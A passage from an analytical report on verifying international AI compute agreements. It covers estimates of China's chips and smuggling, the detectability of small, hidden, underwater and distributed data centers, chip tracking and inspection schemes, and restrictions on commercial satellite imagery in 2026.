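4. 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory.

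Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100e it expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match gives the total some support, but the two figures may not be independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

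Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, report 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a named owner. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million (5.5 percent) to China and the remaining 3.36 million (about 17 percent) to smaller companies and unknown owners.

The 1.12 million figure is probably in H100 equivalents (H100e), not physical chips. ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e, and it estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 alone, which is more than 1.12 million. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A negotiator who read the figure as a count of physical chips would greatly underestimate how many China has.

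The world total is also going out of date quickly. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100e in 2026, those chips alone will exceed the mid-2026 count. Together with the roughly 15 million that customers had received by late 2025, they would make about 38 million by the end of 2026, not counting chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

### China's share and the smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing capacity is larger than Epoch AI's 1.12 million because it includes smuggled chips and those used remotely.

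| Source of computing capacity | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

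The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable because they come largely from the sellers' public filings. The limits of the range for the total are roughly the four low ends and the four high ends added up separately, so the true figure would be near either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a 90 percent range would be nearer 2.2 to 4.0 million. The errors may not be independent, because a chip that someone assumes was smuggled into China could be in Malaysia and already counted in the remote category.

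A companion article instead estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says the two writers compared notes only after finishing, which makes the agreement more persuasive, but the ranges are so wide that it could easily be a coincidence.

Smuggling is difficult to estimate because only failed or careless smugglers leave evidence. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000.

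For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew 200,000 times from a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. The median was 312,000 H100e and the range 176,000 to 565,000. One input was a *Financial Times* report that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in a single quarter. At $40,000 a chip, Epoch AI's assumed price for Nvidia's B300, that would be 25,000 chips. If each had 2.5 times the performance of an H100, a year at that rate would bring in about 250,000 H100e. Smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, which would lower the figure, but the $1 billion was a minimum.

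ChinaTalk's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised its minimum estimate, and the median rose by 30 percent. The number of chips in China hadn't changed, but the public knew more about the smuggling. An increase in such an estimate can therefore reflect more smuggling or better policing, and a government that wanted to look tough on smugglers might raise the estimate by prosecuting more of them.

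Prosecutions can also make private signals public. Investigators may have known about a shipment for months, but once they bring charges, Beijing can see the evidence too. Investigators choose which cases to publicize, so the public cases are not a fair sample.

Sales records would normally list smuggled chips under their first buyer, so most are presumably among the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch AI assigns to smaller or unknown owners. That total exceeds even the highest smuggling estimate of 1,345,000.

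### What Chinese records show

Chinese sources contain more information than one would expect from the small number of Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, 106 operating and 101 announced. Strider sells intelligence to companies and governments, and SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology.

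The researchers searched for Chinese terms such as the one for "intelligence computing center" in material published before March 2025. Where they could, they recorded each site's address, status, capacity, owners and suppliers. They traced company ownership one level up and identified 856 organizations, 88 of which had ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under American sanctions. Ownership records can show who is behind a building, which an image can't.

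Records can also reveal sites that satellites would not find. One center in the list lies 30 meters under the sea off Hainan, in southern China, though its owners had already announced its capacity.

Capacity is the weakest part of the data. Strider and SCSP count more than 750 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), far above the 105 EFLOPS for AI that the Chinese government wanted by 2025. But only about 350 EFLOPS were at operating sites, and some of those sites were still being built in phases and were counted at their full planned size. The researchers also couldn't determine the numerical precision behind each site's figure, and a chip can do about twice as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. The report gives the number of sites behind the total as 184, but its two groups of sites add up to 168.

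An H100 does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so if the operating sites' figures are for 16-bit operations, they come to about 350,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China come to 1.8 million. Some of the difference is growth, since ChinaTalk counted about a year later. Other chips are probably in private data centers whose owners don't advertise them as public computing centers.

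Beijing also publishes national figures. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article linked to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure counts 16-bit operations, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations. Outsiders can rarely compare an official Chinese number with their own, and this comparison depends on Chinese officials specifying which operations they counted.

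Individual Chinese buildings leave fewer public records. Analysts use company registries, procurement records, local announcements and notices such as the one that helped date a building at Horinger. ChinaTalk also used tender documents, in which buyers invite companies to bid for work, to estimate how much computing power Chinese customers rent abroad. Local governments and companies have reasons to publicize a big new computing center, so their announcements tend to come early and overstate the project. Analysts can correct for this bias more easily in a total across many sites than at any one site.

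### Unequal records

Anyone can buy equally sharp satellite images of Texas and Inner Mongolia, but the written evidence is much better for Texas. This is partly because many American authorities put permits online and must answer requests for documents, and partly because opponents of a project can investigate it themselves. Most of what the public knows about xAI's turbines came from people who wanted to stop them, including neighbors, reporters and lawyers who could demand records, hire a plane and sue. Chinese officials publish a good deal, but few people in China could challenge a company like Huawei in this way.

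The gap matters most when analysts convert power into computing capacity, because that step depends on knowing which chips a site uses. An expert's tip led Epoch AI to correct its figures for Meta's site in Ohio. Epoch AI had nearly halved its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu although nothing had visibly changed there, and the new estimate could be just as wrong. Epoch AI probably corrects its errors about American sites sooner than its errors about Chinese ones.

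Beijing could document an American breach largely from public records, while Washington would more often have to rely on secret intelligence to show a Chinese one. China could dismiss that evidence as unsupported, even if it were true. An American government might also conclude that its openness was helping China more than the United States.

American records are not fully open either. Data center developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep a company's name and its power and water needs from residents until late in the process. In Memphis, officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before announcing Colossus, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, and then gave few details about how it would get its power. The Justice Department's national security argument in Mississippi was about who may enforce pollution law, not about secrecy.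 But if the judge had accepted it, the lawsuit would have ended before it could bring out any more evidence.

More secrecy in the United States would narrow the gap in evidence between the two countries by making the evidence worse. American secrecy already hides some of China's computing power. The largest and least certain category in ChinaTalk's estimate is the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad, some of it in data centers run by American companies. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies based in China, and none would say. It wants Washington to require cloud providers to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. That would give the US government a better estimate, but Beijing and everyone else would learn nothing unless the government published the results.

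## Hidden sites, small clusters and the work done inside

Epoch AI's list may leave out more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the missing computers are in buildings too small to stand out from above, and a government that meant to break an agreement might hide others. Even when a site is known, satellite images don't show what its computers are being used for.

### When cooling stops standing out

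Koopmanschap and Barten describe how data centers become harder to recognize from outside as they get smaller. At 10 MW, a data center can still be recognized by its cooling towers or large chillers. At 1 MW, standard designs from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric have no towers and use air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels. Buildings with central chillers account for 19 percent of American commercial floor space. At 0.1 MW, the data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units resemble ones found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

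A drone's camera adds little at a small site, because it shows the same ordinary chiller in more detail. Electricity records become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centers draw a high, flat load day and night, which a utility can easily notice at 10 MW, although smelters and paper mills have similar loads. A steady 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of mid-size American businesses. Small sites also employ fewer people, so fewer can talk about them.

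The 10 MW figure still rests on a single analysis of Clymer's classifier, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may already do better.

Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Several proposals would limit training runs, the long computations that create a model, by the total number of operations each may use. Koopmanschap and Barten list four such limits, all from 2025:

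- 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues
- 10²⁵ in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues
- 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*

The table shows roughly how long a site would take to reach each limit if its H100s ran at a third of their maximum speed, which is about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

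| Site | H100 chips | Cooling seen from above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | Long rows of large units | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Towers or large chillers by a small building | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Like a hotel's | 5 weeks | 1 year | 95 years |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Like a shop's | 1 year | 10 years | 950 years |

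Satellites are fairly well suited to checking a limit of 10²⁷, since breaking it within a year would take a 100 MW site. A single building that looked like a hotel could be enough to break a limit of 10²⁵ in the same time, and a container could be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴.

The proposals would also license or monitor clusters far too small to see. Miotti would require a license at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre at about 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s.

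These comparisons will become less favorable to satellites. Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a site produces, but newer chips do more computing for the same heat, as Google's Omaha buildings show. Training methods are also improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

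Owners of the largest sites benefit from better methods just as owners of small clusters do, and will probably still have the best models. An agreement concerned only with the most capable models of the day could therefore concentrate on big sites, but one meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands would have to cover small ones too.

### Hiding a large site

All this assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, though they say the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their only upper bound comes from sales records, which they expect to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That bound is loose, since a million H100s in one place would need more than a gigawatt of power. They say nobody has studied concealment enough to be confident about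 any of these figures.

A data center needs electricity, chips and staff, and it releases heat. Putting it somewhere unusual hides some of these signs but seldom all of them. Building underground hides the halls from satellites, and the digging can look like mining or ordinary civil engineering, but the heat still has to come out somewhere. Vibration sensors can detect underground machinery only if they are placed near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

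A data center disguised as a factory still has visible cooling equipment and a visible power supply, but a factory could plausibly need both. Trucks and workers come and go as they would at any factory. A broadly similar disguise hid Syria's reactor from outside analysts.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) described infrared imaging as "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. It may work on a warm roof in an empty field. If the data center is disguised as a factory, an analyst would also have to show that the heat came from computers.

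Partial concealment can be enough to break an agreement. In the earlier example of two states and one public report, restraint was worth 2.05 to each state and cheating 1.68. If hiding sites cut the chance of exposure from 60 to 20 percent, cheating would be worth about 2.06 and the agreement would fail. Even then, it would survive if the false alarm rate were 2 percent instead of 10, because restraint would be worth 2.69 and cheating 2.52. So the harder it is to find hidden sites, the more an agreement depends on analysts making few false accusations.

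### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one hiding place in detail. Underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and they failed about an eighth as often as similar servers on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site off Shanghai that was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026.

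The study examines whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100s under water. The chips and their supporting equipment would need about 150 MW, the same power as 625 of Microsoft's underwater data center cylinders. Existing submarine cables carry far more than that, so supplying the power is feasible, and seawater makes cooling easy.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults in the links between chips need a technician to unplug a connector or clean a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spares instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this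 to cost so much and cause such delay that only an operator who valued secrecy above efficiency would do it.

Once such a site was running, it would be hard to detect:

- **Heat:** Except in shallow or calm water, the warmth would mix with the sea and get lost in natural variation. Landsat's thermal pixels are too coarse, and SatVu's sharper HotSat-2 works in a part of the infrared that is poorly suited to measuring sea temperature.
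- **Sound:** Transformers hum at a steady pitch, which an underwater microphone might pick up from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the microphone inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at that pitch.
- **Images:** Neither optical nor radar satellites can see a capsule 30 meters down.

Construction would be much more visible. An underwater data center needs pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the kind of power cable required. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and satellite radar can spot ships that switch them off. Groups outside government already use these methods to track illegal fishing, so much of this evidence could be public. Repair work would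 probably bring ships back later. But a cable that a state laid before the agreement began, or during ordinary commercial work, might attract no attention.

Teague and colleagues recommend layered detection, in which each method covers another's weaknesses. They propose watching shipyards and cable ships, tracking chips, and having the parties agree to host underwater microphones and survey vehicles where such sites might be built. They suggest that a state that refused the microphones would look suspicious. This seems optimistic, since any navy with submarines to protect has a good reason to refuse.

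They conclude that a data center would be much harder to hide at sea than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. That is plausible, but the comparison is one paragraph long and has no calculations for mines or buildings like those they made for the sea. The likelier hiding places have therefore had less study.

A state needs help to build a secret site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government hiding a data center under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one. Building underground or in disguise would probably also cost more and involve more people than building in the open, and any of those people could reveal the site. Concealment therefore makes satellite images less informative but creates more potential whistleblowers and sources for spies, whose reports usually start out as private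 signals.

### One model, many sites

A developer may not need a large site. Companies put many chips in one place because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, normally over links much faster than an internet connection. Distributed training spreads the work over several sites, and some methods reduce the traffic by having each group of chips work longer before exchanging results with the others.

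Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data center, using its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart consider a more worrying case, in which a state replaces one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 clusters of 5,000. Each small cluster would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the 10 MW at which cooling equipment reliably stands out. Even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

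Researchers disagree about how close developers are to training large models across small clusters. Scher and Thiergart found good progress in small experiments and expected large runs to follow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips. It warns that if the trend continues, the physical detectability of leading training runs "could erode within a decade." *The Closing Window* (2026), published in August, still describes training dangerous models across small permitted clusters as something that might become possible.

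Satellite images are nearly useless for detecting computing work split among small data centers, even if every site is visible. Twenty 6 MW data centers would look like unrelated buildings, because the link between them is data traffic, which the images don't show.

*The Closing Window* lists several ways governments could respond to distributed training. They could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or monitor smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. They could also leave the search to intelligence agencies or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) analyzes a well-funded developer who tries to hide a distributed run from a regulator with every advantage. The regulator monitors internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and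 heat, and it inspects suspicious buildings. An institute like Epoch AI has the satellite images and some of the power records. Companies and governments hold the rest, so catching a distributed run would depend mostly on evidence that outsiders never see.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about whistleblowers and about tracking chips from the factory onward, because both could still work if a developer split training among small clusters.

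### What a picture leaves out

An image of a large, well-known site in full operation would look the same whether its chips were training a model, answering users' questions, simulating the weather or sitting idle during a cooling test. Large sites can also complete training runs quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e in August 2026. At a third of full speed, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in less than eight hours and 10²⁷ in about a month. Weekly satellite images could miss the smaller run completely and would show nothing unusual during the larger one.

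A more continuous record of power use might help distinguish training from serving users, since the two put different loads on the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be enough against a state that wanted to disguise one as the other. They think it could work if inspectors first recorded the power pattern of an approved task while checking the code. That requires access to the building and brief access to some of the owner's most closely guarded secrets.

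Images also don't show who is using the chips or how good the resulting models are. The company that owns a building may rent its computers to another company, possibly a foreign one. If training methods improve threefold a year, two identical sites running for the same number of days could produce models of very different ability, depending on what their engineers knew.

### Chips, inspectors and staff

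Scher and Thiergart give satellites a supporting role, as one of the national intelligence tools for noticing new data centers, chip factories and power plants. They advise governments to track chips instead of searching for secret data centers, though they think searching might work if an agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

One argument for counting chips instead of searching for data centers is that small clusters may matter and are easy to hide. Another is that more than 80 percent of the power data centers use goes to work other than AI, so a search would mostly find irrelevant buildings, including some that run governments' classified networks. Chips start out in fewer than 20 factories, where it is practical to count them.

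Under their plan, owners would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample by serial number or a more secure identifier. Cameras and guarded exits, which have a precedent in the START nuclear treaty, would then keep the chips from leaving. To check the work, inspectors could rerun parts of a declared computation in a data center that both governments trusted, but Scher and Thiergart think building one could take up to six years. A simpler method is to limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can be used to answer text questions but cannot usefully join a large training run. Existing equipment could probably do this if inspectors could enter the building.

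*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data center and the outside world. It would record the traffic so that both sides could later check what the computers had done. The paper explicitly excludes the problem of finding undeclared data centers, so some other method would have to locate them first.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The layers are security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They separately list satellite images and open-source intelligence among 15 supplements that they regard as too narrow or clearly possible to evade. In their scheme, images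 help find hidden data centers, which inspectors would then visit.

| Method | What it could establish | Main weakness | Who would see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Location, size and construction of large sites | Small or hidden sites, and any work indoors | Everyone |
| Inspections and cameras | Number of chips at a declared site | The host has to agree | Inspectors and the governments they report to |
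| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began | Whoever keeps the register |
| Devices on chips, cables or power supplies | What the chips computed | Most still need years of development | Possibly both governments, as a pass or fail |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any breach | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | The body that runs the program |

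Baker and colleagues argue that staff could be valuable witnesses because so many people work on a major AI model. They counted 287 people credited with building GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But they acknowledge that a government planning a breach would use a small, carefully chosen group, and that AI systems may soon do more of the work with fewer people.

In principle, these methods are much stronger than satellite images. But in estimating their feasibility, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baker and colleagues say that the technical layers need considerable research before states could trust them. No data center in Horinger or Memphis has foreign inspectors today. Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's consent, so for now their narrow evidence is most of what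 two rivals could both examine.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Open sources are well suited to checking a promise not to build any new gigawatt data center. A gigawatt of cooling would take nearly 600 chillers like those at Colossus 2, and the site would need substations or power plants to match. Construction would take months even at xAI's speed, and Koopmanschap and Barten worry about hidden sites only up to about a tenth of that size. If analysts raised the alarm only when their estimates exceeded 1.4 GW, they would seldom accuse a government that had stayed under 1 GW. The two sides would still have to agree on the unit and the site boundary.

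Such a promise is weak because it forbids so little. A state could keep it and still build ten 100 MW sites in plain view and connect them.

If states promised to declare every site above 10 MW, a photograph of an undeclared data center, backed by records that identify it, could prove a breach. A year without such a photograph would not reassure either side, because open sources cannot confirm that every site has been declared.

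Outsiders can't check a promise to keep training runs below a set number of operations, to use a site only for serving users, or to test models before release. The evidence is in the computers and in what their operators know. Governments care most about what models can do, so the promises they would most want are the hardest to check with satellite images.

Open sources can still set an upper limit on what a known site could have done. Horinger has about 81,000 H100e by Epoch AI's central estimate, so at a third of full speed it would need about 14 months to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations by itself. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 141,000 H100e, it would need about eight months. An analyst who knew nothing about the work inside could therefore reject a claim that Horinger had completed the run alone in three months, but could not rule out that another site had helped.

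## Who can buy the images and who can withhold them

A satellite can photograph a data center without anyone's permission, but an analyst needs a company willing to sell the image, and that company usually needs a license from its own government. In 2026 both big American operators restricted the images they released of the Middle East, in at least one case at the US government's request.

### From the satellite to the analyst

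Operators such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar) own the satellites. Many buyers order through a reseller, such as SkyWatch or Apollo Mapping, which may sell images from several operators. Epoch AI's pictures of Abilene and the first Colossus site carry the credit "Airbus via Apollo Mapping," so they went from a European company through an American reseller to an American nonprofit.

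An image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, depending on the area, resolution and operator, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, says Airbus charges in the low hundreds for one. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price the Federation gives, $300 would buy an image of 20 square kilometers, about six times the area of the Abilene site.

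The table shows what it would cost to watch 50 sites for a year, assuming one image per site each time. It leaves out discounts, repeat images needed because of cloud, and analysts' pay.

| How often | Images a year | Cost at $300 an image | Cost at $3,000 an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 200 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Monthly | 600 | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| Weekly | 2,600 | $780,000 | $7.8 million |

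Monthly images would be enough to follow construction even at xAI's speed. At the higher price they would cost $1.8 million, while a single data center with 100 MW of IT power costs about $3.8 billion according to Epoch AI's model. A government could easily afford the images and a well-funded institute could manage the expense, but most volunteers could not. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict monitoring group Airwars, told CJR she worries that investigators increasingly need expensive images to be believed.

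### What American law allows

Congress set up the current American licensing system in 1992. Companies that operate imaging satellites need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. Such an order would bind a satellite operator, not a newspaper, so it would be hard to challenge as censorship.

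The rules on what companies may sell have loosened a great deal. In 2006, a company had to wait 24 hours before releasing an 82-centimeter image to anyone the government hadn't approved, according to *Eyes Wide Open* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University. The last limits on resolution lapsed in 2023, and one company then published a 16-centimeter radar image. Officials had concluded that foreign operators were catching up and that strict limits would mostly hurt American firms.

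A 2020 revision made most license restrictions temporary, with a commitment to keep them to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary." O'Connor and Curlee wanted to keep these looser rules but also advised the Commerce Department to consider controls on imagery of particular places to protect American and allied forces in a conflict.

An American law, the Kyl-Bingaman amendment of 1996, forbids regulators to license images of Israel that are more detailed than those already routinely on sale. For two decades regulators interpreted this as a limit of 2 meters, but in 2020 they changed it to 40 centimeters because foreign companies were selling sharper images. A fan like those on Google's cooling towers in Omaha would be less than three pixels wide at the old limit and about 14 at the new one. An analyst using American images before 2020 could have found a large data center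 in Israel but would have had trouble estimating its power.

The 1992 law and its regulations required a licensed company to sell any government, on request and on reasonable commercial terms, the data it had collected about that government's own territory. American security and foreign policy interests can override this. Beijing could invoke the requirement to get an American company's pictures of Horinger and check an accusation against Huawei, but would have no right under it to pictures of Memphis.

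### The government as a customer

Washington can also limit access to images by buying them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon bought all the satellite's available time instead of invoking shutter control, so nobody else could order a picture. That would be much harder today, with several operators and hundreds of satellites.

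The US government is one of Planet's largest customers, according to *'It probably will start a precedent'*, an article on Space.com, and CJR reports that Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in a year. When the government asked operators in April 2026 to withhold images, Planet's email to customers described the request as voluntary. Planet also depends on its license, so it may comply with such requests without being ordered to. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) notes that satellite companies generally restrict themselves to avoid sanctions.

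An informal request to withhold images is in some ways worse for outside analysts than shutter control would be. A shutter-control order would have to respect the 2020 limits on area and duration, at least on paper. When a company withholds images as a favor to an important customer, there is no published text, and analysts who lose access have no order to appeal.

The government's spending also makes more evidence public. O'Connor and Curlee point out that officials who learn something from a spy satellite can buy a commercial picture of the same place and release that instead. The government therefore has its own reasons to want the commercial imagery market to do well.

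### Ukraine in 2025

In March 2025, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought and shared through a government platform. The suspension required no action by a regulator because the government, as the buyer, could stop sharing the images itself.

A government that relied on such a platform to check on a rival would have lost its evidence overnight for reasons unrelated to the rival's conduct. Other governments evidently noticed, since CJR reports that companies like Vantor then saw more interest from states that wanted their own "sovereign" satellites and data.

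A state can sometimes restrict images of its territory by asking satellite companies. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with companies it didn't name to limit the distribution of images of its territory because Russia might exploit them.

### The Middle East in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. On March 6 Planet began holding new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. In a notice to customers, reported in an AFP story on SpaceWar, Planet exempted Iran and didn't say whether Washington had asked for the delay. Before the war, customers usually received images within hours.

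The following week Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases (Arab News, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). On April 4 it announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, starting with those from March 9. Planet said the government had asked all imagery providers to do the same (Shakil, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters, 2026). Planet would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

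Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor was applying its own "enhanced access controls" to parts of the Middle East, which can limit who may order new images or buy old ones. The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile unless the request went to only some operators or Vantor didn't need one.

Planet restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but restrictions continued elsewhere in the trade. On October 6, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that over the previous six months they might have encountered "no-go security zones" for which it could not deliver high-resolution images. These were in the Middle East and even in some places in Europe and North America. The zones had recently shrunk, but the company didn't say where the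 European and North American ones were.

By late November the restrictions were growing again. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on satellite companies. *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Planet had again limited its images at Washington's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon that outsiders use to assess harm to civilians.

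Planet and the government cited the safety of troops. A delay makes sense for that purpose, because a picture of parked aircraft is most useful to an attacker on the day it is taken. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold did. He guessed that the real motive was embarrassment. Planet's pictures had helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school and killed 175 people, which the Pentagon initially disputed. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran had other sources. Lair can't prove the motive, but his point about two weeks is strong. Nobody in government answered CJR's questions.

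### What a blackout would hide at a data center

A delay of four days or even two weeks would hardly matter for data centers, since construction takes many months. An indefinite hold is more serious. Planet's lasted almost four months, from March 9 to early July. xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in under six months, so a four-month gap in images could cover most of a similar project.

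When the images resumed, an analyst would still see the chillers but would have lost the date they appeared and any sign that the site was running during the gap, such as moving fans or vapor. A state that had promised a pause could run a finished site during the blackout and switch it off before the images resumed, leaving no trace in them.

The restricted area included some AI data centers, among them Khazna's site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. It is one of the few sites outside the United States and China whose construction analysts have described publicly in detail, using images from 2024 and 2025. Anyone trying to repeat that analysis with Planet's images in the spring of 2026 would have had nothing newer than March 8. Planet's announcements didn't cover Inner Mongolia or Tennessee.

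### Suppliers outside American control

The open evidence on data centers already depends heavily on Europe. Every satellite image of a data center in the Federation's guide comes from Airbus or the Sentinel satellites, including one of an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in China. Airbus's sharpest commercial satellites take images with 30-centimeter pixels. The company's images of Colossus show the rows of air-cooled chillers clearly enough to count, so Epoch AI could still use its cooling method if American operators withheld their images.

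The French, German and Spanish governments own part of Airbus, so it is subject to some political control. The company declined to discuss its Middle East policy with CJR, saying only that it complies with all applicable sanctions, export controls and international rules. But during the blackout, reporters bought high-resolution images from Airbus, including for an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran.

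Resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer pictures from European, South American and Asian satellites. An analyst can use these to fill gaps, but each reseller is another company that can refuse an order.

The Sentinel images are the hardest to keep from a poor or unpopular buyer because they are free, but the European Union can delay their release. In July 2026 the Council of the European Union (2026) told the European Commission to hold back Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical data over part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that American officials had asked for this on May 26, seven weeks earlier. Two weeks after the decision, the EU's official journal published a notice that it was void, without explanation.

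The Commission also applied restrictions beyond the published decision. In late October the investigative group Bellingcat found that Sentinel pictures of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. The Commission then confirmed that it applied "restrictive measures" but wouldn't say where, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit*. A spokeswoman said it makes such measures public only if the Council overrules them. An earlier hint came in 2025, when Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported abrupt gaps in the public Sentinel-2 archive.

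Geoawesome, a website about mapping, notes that a one-day delay makes the images less useful for following fast events but not for later analysis. The delay therefore matters little for studying data centers. Secrecy about what is withheld is more troubling, since an outsider can't tell whether a missing picture was held back or lost to a technical fault.

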